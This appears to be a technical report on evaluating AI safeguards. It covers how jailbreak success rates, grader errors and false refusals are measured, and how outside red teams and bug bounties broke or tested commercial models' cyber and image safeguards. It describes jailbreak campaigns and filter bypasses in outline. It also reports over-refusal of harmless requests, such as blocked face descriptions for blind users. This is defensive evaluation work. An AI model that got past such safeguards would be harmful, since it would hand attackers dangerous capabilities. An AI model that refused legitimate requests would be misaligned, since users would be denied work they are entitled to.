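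A text-only output filter is worth adding to guard against requests for dangerous instructions, because the harm is in the words of the answer. It is a poor substitute for checking the image and text together when the harm depends on what the picture shows. To choose between two filters, a developer should run each behind the existing layers on the same attacks, count the harmful answers that still reach the user, and then give the attackers time to adapt to each version.

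## Counting successes, failures and false refusals

An attack success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets, who judges the answers and which requests are in the test. Changing any of these can move the rate by tens of percentage points, even when the model and its defences stay the same.

### One try or many

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

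1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 64%. The same attack on the same stack therefore has a success rate of 2% per attempt and 64% per request.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found published comparisons between attacks that were given different numbers of tries. In one, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new attack had generated 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, while the older one had generated only one. With 392 independent tries per request, an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once on 98% of requests.

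The researchers also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the model's word choice set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was graded as harmful. In an earlier evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though with a slightly different grader. Testers should therefore repeat the unaltered request as often as they repeat the attack, or they may credit the attack with successes that came from repetition.

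The budget given to each attack can also change which one ranks higher. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that rewrites requests with one that uses a fictional scenario. The rewriting attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, when it could generate up to 25 answers per request and the fictional-scenario attack only one. When both were limited to five answers, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the other's rose to 66%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

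### Why real tries are not independent

The formula assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed on 4% of tries. The average is still 2%, but after 50 tries the attacker has succeeded on 43.5% of requests, not the 64% the formula gives. If 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate stays at 2% however many times the attacker tries.

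Estimating p separately for each request causes the opposite error. A request with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimate of zero, which stays zero however many more tries the attacker makes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by assuming that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries N,

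success within N tries ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance per try, so the success rate climbs slowly. From 100 tries per request, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12 for the request-by-request estimates. The tests used two text models without a surrounding stack, so the curve may fit a layered system less well.

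Other links between tries are specific to stacks. A filter with fixed rules gives the same verdict to the same prompt every time, so resending a blocked prompt is useless. An attacker who learns from each reply has a better chance on later tries, while monitoring that suspends the account prevents any more. As a quick check that the tries differ, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct answers to a request by the number of tries. A result near 1 is good, while a result near 0 means that the testers mostly repeated one try.

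### Queries, hours and universal jailbreaks

Testers can also measure how soon an attack first succeeds. If s of M recorded tries succeeded, and the tries are put in random order, the first success comes on average at position

(M + 1) / (s + 1)

With four successes in 100 tries, the first success is expected at about the 20th try. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports the median of this figure over requests with at least one success. The median should be reported with the share of requests that never succeeded. Otherwise, a stack that fails on two of 100 requests, after five tries each, looks weaker than one that fails on 90 of 100, after 20 tries each.

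The number of hours to the first success includes the time spent designing the attack, which query counts leave out. The calculation must also include testers who find nothing. Suppose three of five testers find a jailbreak after 10, 25 and 40 hours, and the other two stop at 60 hours without finding one. The successful testers took 25 hours on average, but the median for all five is 40. These figures depend on the testers' skill and tools, so defences that last 40 hours against volunteers may fail much sooner against specialists.

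The success rate per request doesn't show whether any single jailbreak works widely. An attacker might succeed on all ten requests in a test by finding a different prompt for each, even if the best of those prompts works on only two. The per-request rate is then 100%, but the most universal jailbreak covers 20%. Testers should measure coverage on requests that weren't used to find the jailbreak. Coverage matters most for the long projects that OpenAI worries about, because a universal jailbreak saves the attacker from having to find a new prompt for each question.

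### What zero successes mean

None of the 300 attempts against the seven-layer stack on Llama-2 succeeded. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible, set the chance of 300 straight failures to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a rough upper 95% limit on the success rate. Here there were 300 attempts, three searches on each of 100 requests, so the limit is 1% if the attempts are independent. But searches on the same request tend to end the same way. If they always did, there would be only 100 independent results and the limit would be about 3%.

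Even a true success rate of 1% would give an attacker about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 independent attempts. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts without a success.

The limit also applies only to the attacks in the test. Repeating the evolutionary search would never have revealed how much weaker the guard model on Vicuna was against the attacker model. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore describe the zero as no successful attack found within the search budget.

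### How graders get it wrong

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models and graded the answers in several ways. One attack, which translated requests into less common languages, had the highest score of the eight, 96%, on a keyword check that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It had the lowest score, 2.7%, when a language model graded how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers then read 50 of the answers from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

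Better graders also make mistakes, and overall accuracy can hide them. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six published graders on the same human-labelled answers. On 330 answers that were not outright refusals, the grader from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time. But people had labelled only 73 of these answers as successful jailbreaks, so a grader that called everything a failure would have been right 78% of the time. About a third of the answers the JailbreakBench grader flagged were false alarms. JADES, the best grader in the comparison, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks in this set.

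In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested automated graders on 596 human-labelled answers. Three general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. A classifier trained for the job caught 97%, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless.

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked their grader with unusual care. They had it grade the same material twice in 6,474 cases, and its verdict changed in 4.7% of them, even though it was set to be as predictable as possible. They therefore had it grade each answer five times and took the majority verdict. The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, many of them from successful attacks. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have understated the evolutionary search's success rate by 7 to 9 points against every defence except the guard model. A second grader, from another developer, judged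 167 of the 240 answers harmful.

One of the two researchers then labelled 618 answers without seeing the automated verdicts. The automated labels had caught 69% of the answers that this annotator called harmful. Most of the sample was answers on which the grader had given conflicting verdicts or refused to judge, so the 69% doesn't represent its normal accuracy. But the annotator also disagreed with the grader on 17 of the 80 sampled answers for which all five verdicts had been the same. Repeated grading removes random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

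False alarms distort the success rate much more when each request is tried many times. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and a model gives 100 harmless answers to each request, about 63% of requests will appear to have succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times. The estimated success rate per request was 100% using the keyword check, 50% using the language-model grader, and about 42% when one of the researchers read the answers. With one answer per request, both automated methods had given 0%, so repetition did uncover harmful answers, though far fewer than the keyword check suggested.

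### Correcting for grader error

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply their correction to AI graders:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For attack success, sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of other answers that it does not flag. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 20% of answers. The corrected attack success rate is 0.19 / 0.69, or about 27.5%. At that rate, 275 of 1,000 answers would be harmful. The grader would flag about 193 of those and about 7 of the other 725, for a total of 200, which matches the observed 20%.

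The evaluator has to estimate both error rates from human labels, and that adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate θ as

[p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)²·q₀(1−q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1−q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate among n graded answers, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful answers, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ others. With 1,000 graded answers and 100 human labels of each kind, the example becomes 27.5% plus or minus about 5.5 points. The uncorrected figure would have been 20% plus or minus 2.5, which looks more precise but excludes the better estimate.

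The correction is unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because its denominator is then close to zero. The grader is close to guessing, and small errors in either estimate can change the result enormously. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns against measuring a grader's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. In tests on exam questions, doing this could make the weaker model look reliably better.

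*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on image attacks, compared a majority vote of automated graders with human labels. On answers to harmful prompts, the vote had a sensitivity of about 0.82 and a specificity of 0.90. On answers to harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, these fell to 0.58 and 0.77, and the vote flagged 352 of 1,435 answers as harmful, while people flagged 45. Correcting the 352 with the error rates from the harmful prompts would overestimate the harm rate at 20%, compared with 3% from the human labels.

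An evaluator therefore needs people to label a random sample of the answers being graded, for each stack and each main type of attack. The 69% from Alotaibi and Ahmed's hard sample would be the wrong number for the formula. The correction applies to single answers. For a success rate over many tries, people have to check the final verdict on each request, because false alarms accumulate over the tries.

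### Grading answers to pictures

A grader that reads only text can miss harm that depends on the picture, just as a text-only output filter can. Giving the grader the picture helps, but it may then misread the picture just as the model did.

*EviSafe* (2026) instead gives the grader a written annotation of the relevant evidence. In a check of 200 records, the grader's decisions matched those of human annotators 92.5% of the time. This works for a fixed benchmark with annotated pictures, but an attacker who keeps producing new pictures would create a lot of annotation work.

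A model can also give a safe answer by accident. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, had people rate separately whether the model recognised the picture and whether its answer was safe. One open model clearly misread 22.5% of the pictures. If a model mistakes a weapon for a toy and responds harmlessly, the attack has failed, but the result is weak evidence about the model's safety training. A successor with better vision might give the harmful answer.

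Noe and colleagues also used a five-point scale that separates useful safe answers from useless ones. For questions asking permission to do something dangerous, adding a picture lowered the share of unsafe answers from 10.7% to 7.5%. But the share of good, usable answers fell from 69% to 50%, because several models had switched to short replies that were safe but unhelpful. A count of unsafe answers alone would have shown this as a small improvement.

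A content filter at the cloud provider rejected some requests, so the researchers could not get GPT-5's answers to them. Leaving these cases out makes sense in a test of the model alone, but an end-to-end test should count them as blocks and include them in the denominator.

### Choosing harmless requests

Testers have to send harmless requests through the whole stack, with the same settings they use for the attacks. Their choice of harmless requests can greatly change the false refusal rate they measure. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their probes to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At the same threshold, it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in their main benchmark and 15% of those in another. Two developers who both advertise a 1% false refusal rate may therefore have very different filters.

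Testers should report false refusals separately for ordinary traffic and for harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as those from nurses and security researchers, because a single average can hide a high refusal rate in the second group. Suppose 1% of harmless traffic is on sensitive subjects, and the stack refuses 40% of it along with 0.1% of everything else. The overall false refusal rate is only about 0.5%, but the product is of little use to people whose work involves those subjects.

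For a vision-language model, the harmless set should include screenshots, forms, medical photographs and other pictures that people really send, as well as harmless requests in the same visual format as the attacks. If the stack refuses both the attacks and the harmless requests that share their format, it may be reacting to the format rather than the harm.

Live traffic is unlabelled, so a developer can count the requests that its filters block, but people have to review a random sample of them to find out how many were harmless. The filter log omits requests that the model itself refused, so the reviewers also need a sample of the model's answers. Low rates require large samples, because the limit for zero results applies here too. A sample of 300 harmless requests with no refusals is still compatible with a false refusal rate of 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about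 6,000 harmless requests with no refusals.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which rules out comparing a rate based on one try with a rate based on 392. Each rate must also measure its quantity accurately.

The second condition can fail even when the same grader judges both systems. In one of the researchers' examples, two systems each give harmful answers to half of the attacks, and the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. The grader's mistakes are mostly false alarms for one system and mostly misses for the other, so the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%, although the systems are equally safe.

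The requests may also fail to represent the harm they are supposed to test. One evaluation included questions about using dating apps among its "harmful" requests. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the evaluation's ten requests about political activity clearly broke the policy it was meant to test. A model that answers the other nine may be behaving appropriately, yet each answer raises its attack success rate.

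Comparing stacks also requires matching their false refusal rates, as McKenzie and colleagues did. If one stack lets through 5% of attacks and refuses 8% of harmless requests, while another lets through 10% and refuses 2%, neither is clearly better. Before the attacks begin, evaluators should agree on a false refusal rate, set each stack's thresholds to meet it on one set of harmless requests, and confirm it on a second set. If they adjust the thresholds after seeing the attacks, they can pick settings that happen to stop those attacks, which will overstate how well the stack would do against the next attacker. Some layers, such as refusal training and system prompts, have no adjustable threshold. Where this makes an exact match impossible, evaluators can test each stack at several filter settings and compare the curves of attack success against false refusals, rerunning the attack at every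 setting so that it can adapt.

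## Outside testing of deployed systems

Government institutes, hired red-teaming companies and members of the public also attack commercial systems, usually at the developer's invitation. They test the product that customers use, or something close to it, with filters that no university laboratory could rebuild.

Some companies test their systems through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, the forerunners of the filters that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic made the filters more lenient and let the public attack the new version for a week in February. One participant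 then found a universal jailbreak. The earlier 3,000 hours of testing were therefore weak evidence about the security of a version that customers could have used.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted organisations and lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes the cyber safeguards. A probe screens all of Fable's traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The results from both determine whether the system blocks the conversation and falls back to Opus 4.8.

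Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so comparing them isolates Fable's added safeguards better than most comparisons of commercial models can. On ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. On a broad set of harmful requests covering 16 policy areas, sent without a system prompt, Fable responded harmlessly 96.9% of the time and Mythos 97.1%, a difference within the margin of error. So the added safeguards seem to act mainly in the areas they were built for.

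The comparison also shows that an attacker who got past Fable's safeguards would gain a great deal on some tasks but little on others. When the task was to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos succeeded in 88.4% of trials and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, in 8.8%. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws, the rates were 83.8% and 78.1%.

Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those ExploitBench runs, so 407 out of 410 doesn't measure resistance to attack. The comparison also can't separate the probe's effect from the classifier's. Since Fable and Mythos share the same refusal training, it doesn't show how much that training contributes either.

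Anthropic published figures on one other layer, the system prompt used on Claude's website. Fable's share of harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 96.9% to 98.5% with a near-final version of that prompt. Its refusal rate for harmless requests on sensitive subjects also rose, from 0.01% to 0.49%.

### Who attacked Fable 5's safeguards

For most of the attacks, Anthropic wrote a series of hacking tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. If a tester failed, it was probably because of the safeguards and not because the model lacked skill. Many testers tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's.

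| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions; some steps of longer tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 version | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly the Opus 4.8 version | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five on another method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
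| 10a Labs | Mostly the Opus 4.8 version | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 version | Not stated | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | Single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

The UK AI Security Institute and the unnamed partner both sent single requests to the launch version of the safeguards. The partner got no harmful answers, while the institute had a working jailbreak within hours. This is most likely because the partner relied on published jailbreaks, whereas the institute developed its own. In laboratory tests, Nasr and colleagues found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

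The institute did not reliably get Fable to complete long tasks in the time it had, although its testers were working on changes that might achieve this. It also warned against reading the hours it spent as a measure of how robust Fable is compared with other models. The testing period was short, and the testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks that use tools.

At launch, Anthropic cited more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak, but the roughly 1,000 hours in the system card refer to the public bounty, which tested Opus 4.8. Testers made about 100,000 attempts in that time, or one every 36 seconds, which is very little time for tasks that can take many steps. Two of those attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.002%. The private bounty, which tested Fable, had no successes in 2,000 submissions. Even if the submissions were independent, that gives an upper limit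 of about 0.15% on the success rate. This limit is 75 times the public rate, so the private results can't establish that Fable was as hard to beat as the Opus version.

Participants in both bounties worked under restrictions that a real attacker might not face. They had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker had neither restriction. It completed 73% of its tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its ordinary safeguards, compared with 5% against Fable. The tasks were short and some were fairly innocuous, so the drop is more informative than the 5% figure.

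Trajectory Labs was limited more by time than by access. The company had developed its Firefox attack on an earlier version of the safeguards, and took five days to make it work against the launch version. Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The Firefox result is roughly consistent with that for one difficult task, but the institute needed only hours to get answers to single questions.

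### Find, repair and retest at OpenAI

The UK institute had already bypassed the safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's universal jailbreak obtained prohibited content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks with tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then the newest ChatGPT. This may well be the same test.

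OpenAI and the institute worked in rounds on GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the stack, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. Some allowed the model to carry out long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The testers often needed only hours to find a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

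The institute had much more information than an ordinary attacker. It could read the exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and it saw the classifiers' labels as they appeared. The hours it spent finding attacks therefore can't be compared directly with the hours an outsider would need. Still, each set of repairs left other weaknesses for a well-informed attacker to find.

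By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The card does not give the number of rounds, the success rate of each jailbreak or the result of any retest the institute did of the final fixes, so a reader can't tell whether the later jailbreaks were harder to find than the earlier ones.

Four private companies also tested GPT-5.6, with similar access, for more than a month starting June 3. Before launch, OpenAI fixed every problem they found, but it does not say how many there were.

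OpenAI's own automated search used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly what 1,000 of those chips could do in a month. It reports the best universal jailbreak from that search in unusual detail, using success on CyberGym tasks:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, normal model ability | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
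| Jailbreak, with the initial safeguards | 10.0% |
| Same jailbreak, after repairs | 0% |

Most commercial tests lack a control like the figures with blocking switched off. These figures show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so the safeguards, rather than worse answers caused by the jailbreak, explain the fall from 83% to 10%. But the final 0% applies only to an attack that OpenAI had already worked to block. The institute's experience suggests that someone who looked for a new attack might still succeed.

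A good retest needs to go beyond replaying the old attack, as OpenAI's did for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Neither the cyber jailbreaks reported for earlier models nor systematic variations of known attacks produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. However, searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then repaired those too.

Four private companies also tested Astra and found no qualifying jailbreak. This result is hard to compare with GPT-5.6's because the criteria differed. For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak initially counted as universal if it produced prohibited content on several examples, and OpenAI then examined it on longer tasks. A jailbreak of Astra counted only if it got past the policy and preserved the model's ability. Testers of GPT-5.6 could also read the monitor's reasoning, but the Astra card mentions no such access.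 Nor does the card list a safeguard test by the UK institute among its jailbreak tests.

SecureBio tested both models, so its results allow a more direct comparison. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the GPT-5.6 family. But Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol, so it refused nearly five times as many of them.

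### A bypass that led to a suspension

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable became available again on July 1.

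*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a US official confirmed the order. It also reports Anthropic's complaint at the time that the company had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

Anthropic disputes that the bypass was dangerous, but not that it worked. The company ran the same tasks on other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the reported examples gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have allowed, because the tests covered only the examples in Amazon's report.

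Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how large that increase is, so outsiders can't judge whether the change was worthwhile.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK institute's counterpart in the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both versions "extraordinarily strong". This is more an expert opinion than a test result, because Anthropic doesn't report the hours spent, number of attempts or success rates.

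Much of the disagreement arose because there was no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy the technique is to obtain. The Amazon bypass would probably score low for added ability, even though it got past the filters.

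SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the model's launch and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. Anthropic has since started a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for review. It later reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the next version, which leaves open how many less severe ones it knew of.

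### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Attacks on the best-protected models appear to have become harder. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, of two models released six months apart, the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

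The improvement is concentrated in the subjects that developers worry about most. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harms. This 30-fold difference within one model is nearly as large as the 40-fold difference between generations. A single figure for the effort needed to jailbreak a product would hide this variation between subjects.

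Counts from 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, offer further support, with reservations. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* reports that the number of catalogued jailbreaks that still worked fell across successive Anthropic models, from 130 for Opus 4.7 to 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable test short, and 0DIN expects the 11 to rise. The counts also cover only existing techniques, which developers may have seen and trained against.

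OpenAI's figures for the model layer alone call for similar caution. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts came from automated attackers trying to beat earlier models, which put Sol at a disadvantage. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes the result somewhat more convincing.

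Hours and GPU-hours are also poor units for tracking progress over several years, because skilled teams get faster as they learn a developer's products and automated attackers become more efficient. OpenAI estimated that one part of its search for jailbreaks in Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, less than a third of the figure for GPT-5.6. Astra's test wasn't necessarily easier, because the estimate leaves out the computing used by the attacking models and covers only part of the work.

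To track the trend properly, the same team would need to attack old and new products with the same access and the best methods available at the time of each test. Attacking old products again with new methods would also help. If a product that once took six hours to break now takes one, the difference measures the attackers' progress, which a comparison of launch-day figures leaves out.

### What outsiders can and cannot learn

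The defence stacks of Fable and GPT-5.6 serve real customers, and their developers have trained and tuned every layer, unlike the stacks that Alotaibi and Ahmed built around small models from 2023.

Outside testers usually can't test each layer of a system's defences separately. The public accounts of the institute's jailbreaks aren't detailed enough to show which layer failed, or whether the model would have refused with the filters off. Developers can provide the access needed to find out, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the option of switching off particular defences during a test. That work, which ran from May to August according to CyberScoop, concerned biological misuse of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

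OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card contains one clue about how layers overlap. On a deliberately difficult set of cyber examples, the monitoring system caught 74.9% of prompts, 79.8% of generated answers and 80.6% overall. If "overall" means that at least one of the two checks caught an example, checking prompts as well as answers raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. Two independent checks with those rates would have caught about 95%. But OpenAI doesn't define the three figures, and they may not cover exactly the same examples.

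The product also changes during the test. OpenAI kept revising GPT-5.6's safeguards while the private companies were attacking them, and Anthropic added a classifier to Fable within weeks of its release. Such changes are desirable, since the tests are meant to find faults early, but they mean that testers may have attacked different versions of the defences in different weeks. If so, the combined success rate doesn't describe any single version of the system. Testers should record the version of every layer with each attempt, and repeat a sample of the earlier attacks on the final version.

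Timing also determines what developers can do with the results. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute could still find faults afterwards, but the developer could no longer fix them before customers and attackers had the product.

These tests provide little evidence about image inputs. The accounts of jailbreak testing for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Astra do not mention images, and the tasks they describe involve text, code and tools. OpenAI did test GPT-5.6 and Astra on harmful combinations of text and images, but separately from these attacks. Probes and output filters might also protect against requests in images, while a prompt check trained mostly on text might not. The published results don't show whether this is so, and an evaluator of a vision-language model should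 therefore treat a successful text-only test as evidence about text inputs only.

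## What developers publish about their own image defences

Developers can switch off their own filters, see which layer caught a request and repeat a test on every version of a product, which outside testers usually can't do. Companies publish some of the results in their models' system cards, and OpenAI has done so for images since 2023. One of its cards, from April 2026, shows how two layers performed on the same harmful images, separately and together.

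### GPT-4V in 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports separate results for refusal training and for a larger stack of defences. To train the refusals, OpenAI took harmful text requests and replaced a phrase or two in each with images. After training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. OpenAI built some of its tests in the same way as the training examples. If the 97.2% comes from such a test, the model might refuse less often when harmful requests are hidden in a way it wasn't trained on.

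OpenAI tested the larger stack by turning text requests that the model should refuse into screenshots. The model and the "refusal system" around it together refused 100% of them, which was the company's internal target. The card's text doesn't give the number of screenshots or the refusal rate of the model alone. If there were 100 screenshots, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true failure rate of 3%.

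A model can improve all of these scores by refusing more, and the card's text gives no false refusal rate. It does describe how refusals affected some users. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for visually impaired people, tested GPT-4V with a group that grew to 16,000 blind and low-vision testers. Many wanted to know what the people in their photographs looked like, and some asked about pictures of themselves. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse most questions about people's identity, age or race, so it started designing a way for the Be My Eyes product to describe faces without naming anyone.

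The card also names 25 outside experts who tested the model. They found that it usually refused to write about a well-known hate group but was less reliable with obscure groups and with symbols. OpenAI describes their findings in six areas but does not say how many attempts they made or how long they spent.

### Filters for images that the model makes

In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the feature could transform user-supplied images and reliably include text in the images it generated. The system could therefore output harmful instructions as an image, which a text-only filter cannot check.

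The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempts to get the system to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a limited number of the results accurate enough to possibly help. In response, OpenAI applied a biology policy written for images to everything that enters or leaves the generator.

An image generator's stack has to handle the same mix of typed requests and uploaded pictures as a VLM's, although the generator is not strictly a VLM because it answers with an image. In Images 2.0, safety classifiers check the request before it reaches the generator. A monitor, which is a multimodal model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, then checks all the text and images sent to the generator, and later checks the finished image before the user sees it. Because the same monitor does both checks,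 if it misjudges an uploaded image, it may also misjudge an edited version of it.

### Two layers on the same images

OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images that break its policies and used an automated grader to identify the images that did. It then recorded whether the check on the prompt and the check on the finished image would have caught each one. The company tested an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons and uses tools before making the image.

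| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policies | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 harmful images that the image check missed, or 69%, which is only slightly below the 77% it caught overall. In thinking mode, it caught 49 of the 107 that the image check missed, or 46%, compared with 48% overall.

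The two checks' misses were close to independent. If they were fully independent, both checks would miss 2.9% of harmful images in instant mode and 12.0% in thinking mode. The measured figures were 3.9% and 12.5%. The formula for two layers gives correlations of about 0.08 in instant mode and 0.02 in thinking mode. By Yang's measure, the pair is equivalent to 1.8 independent layers in instant mode and almost exactly two in thinking mode.

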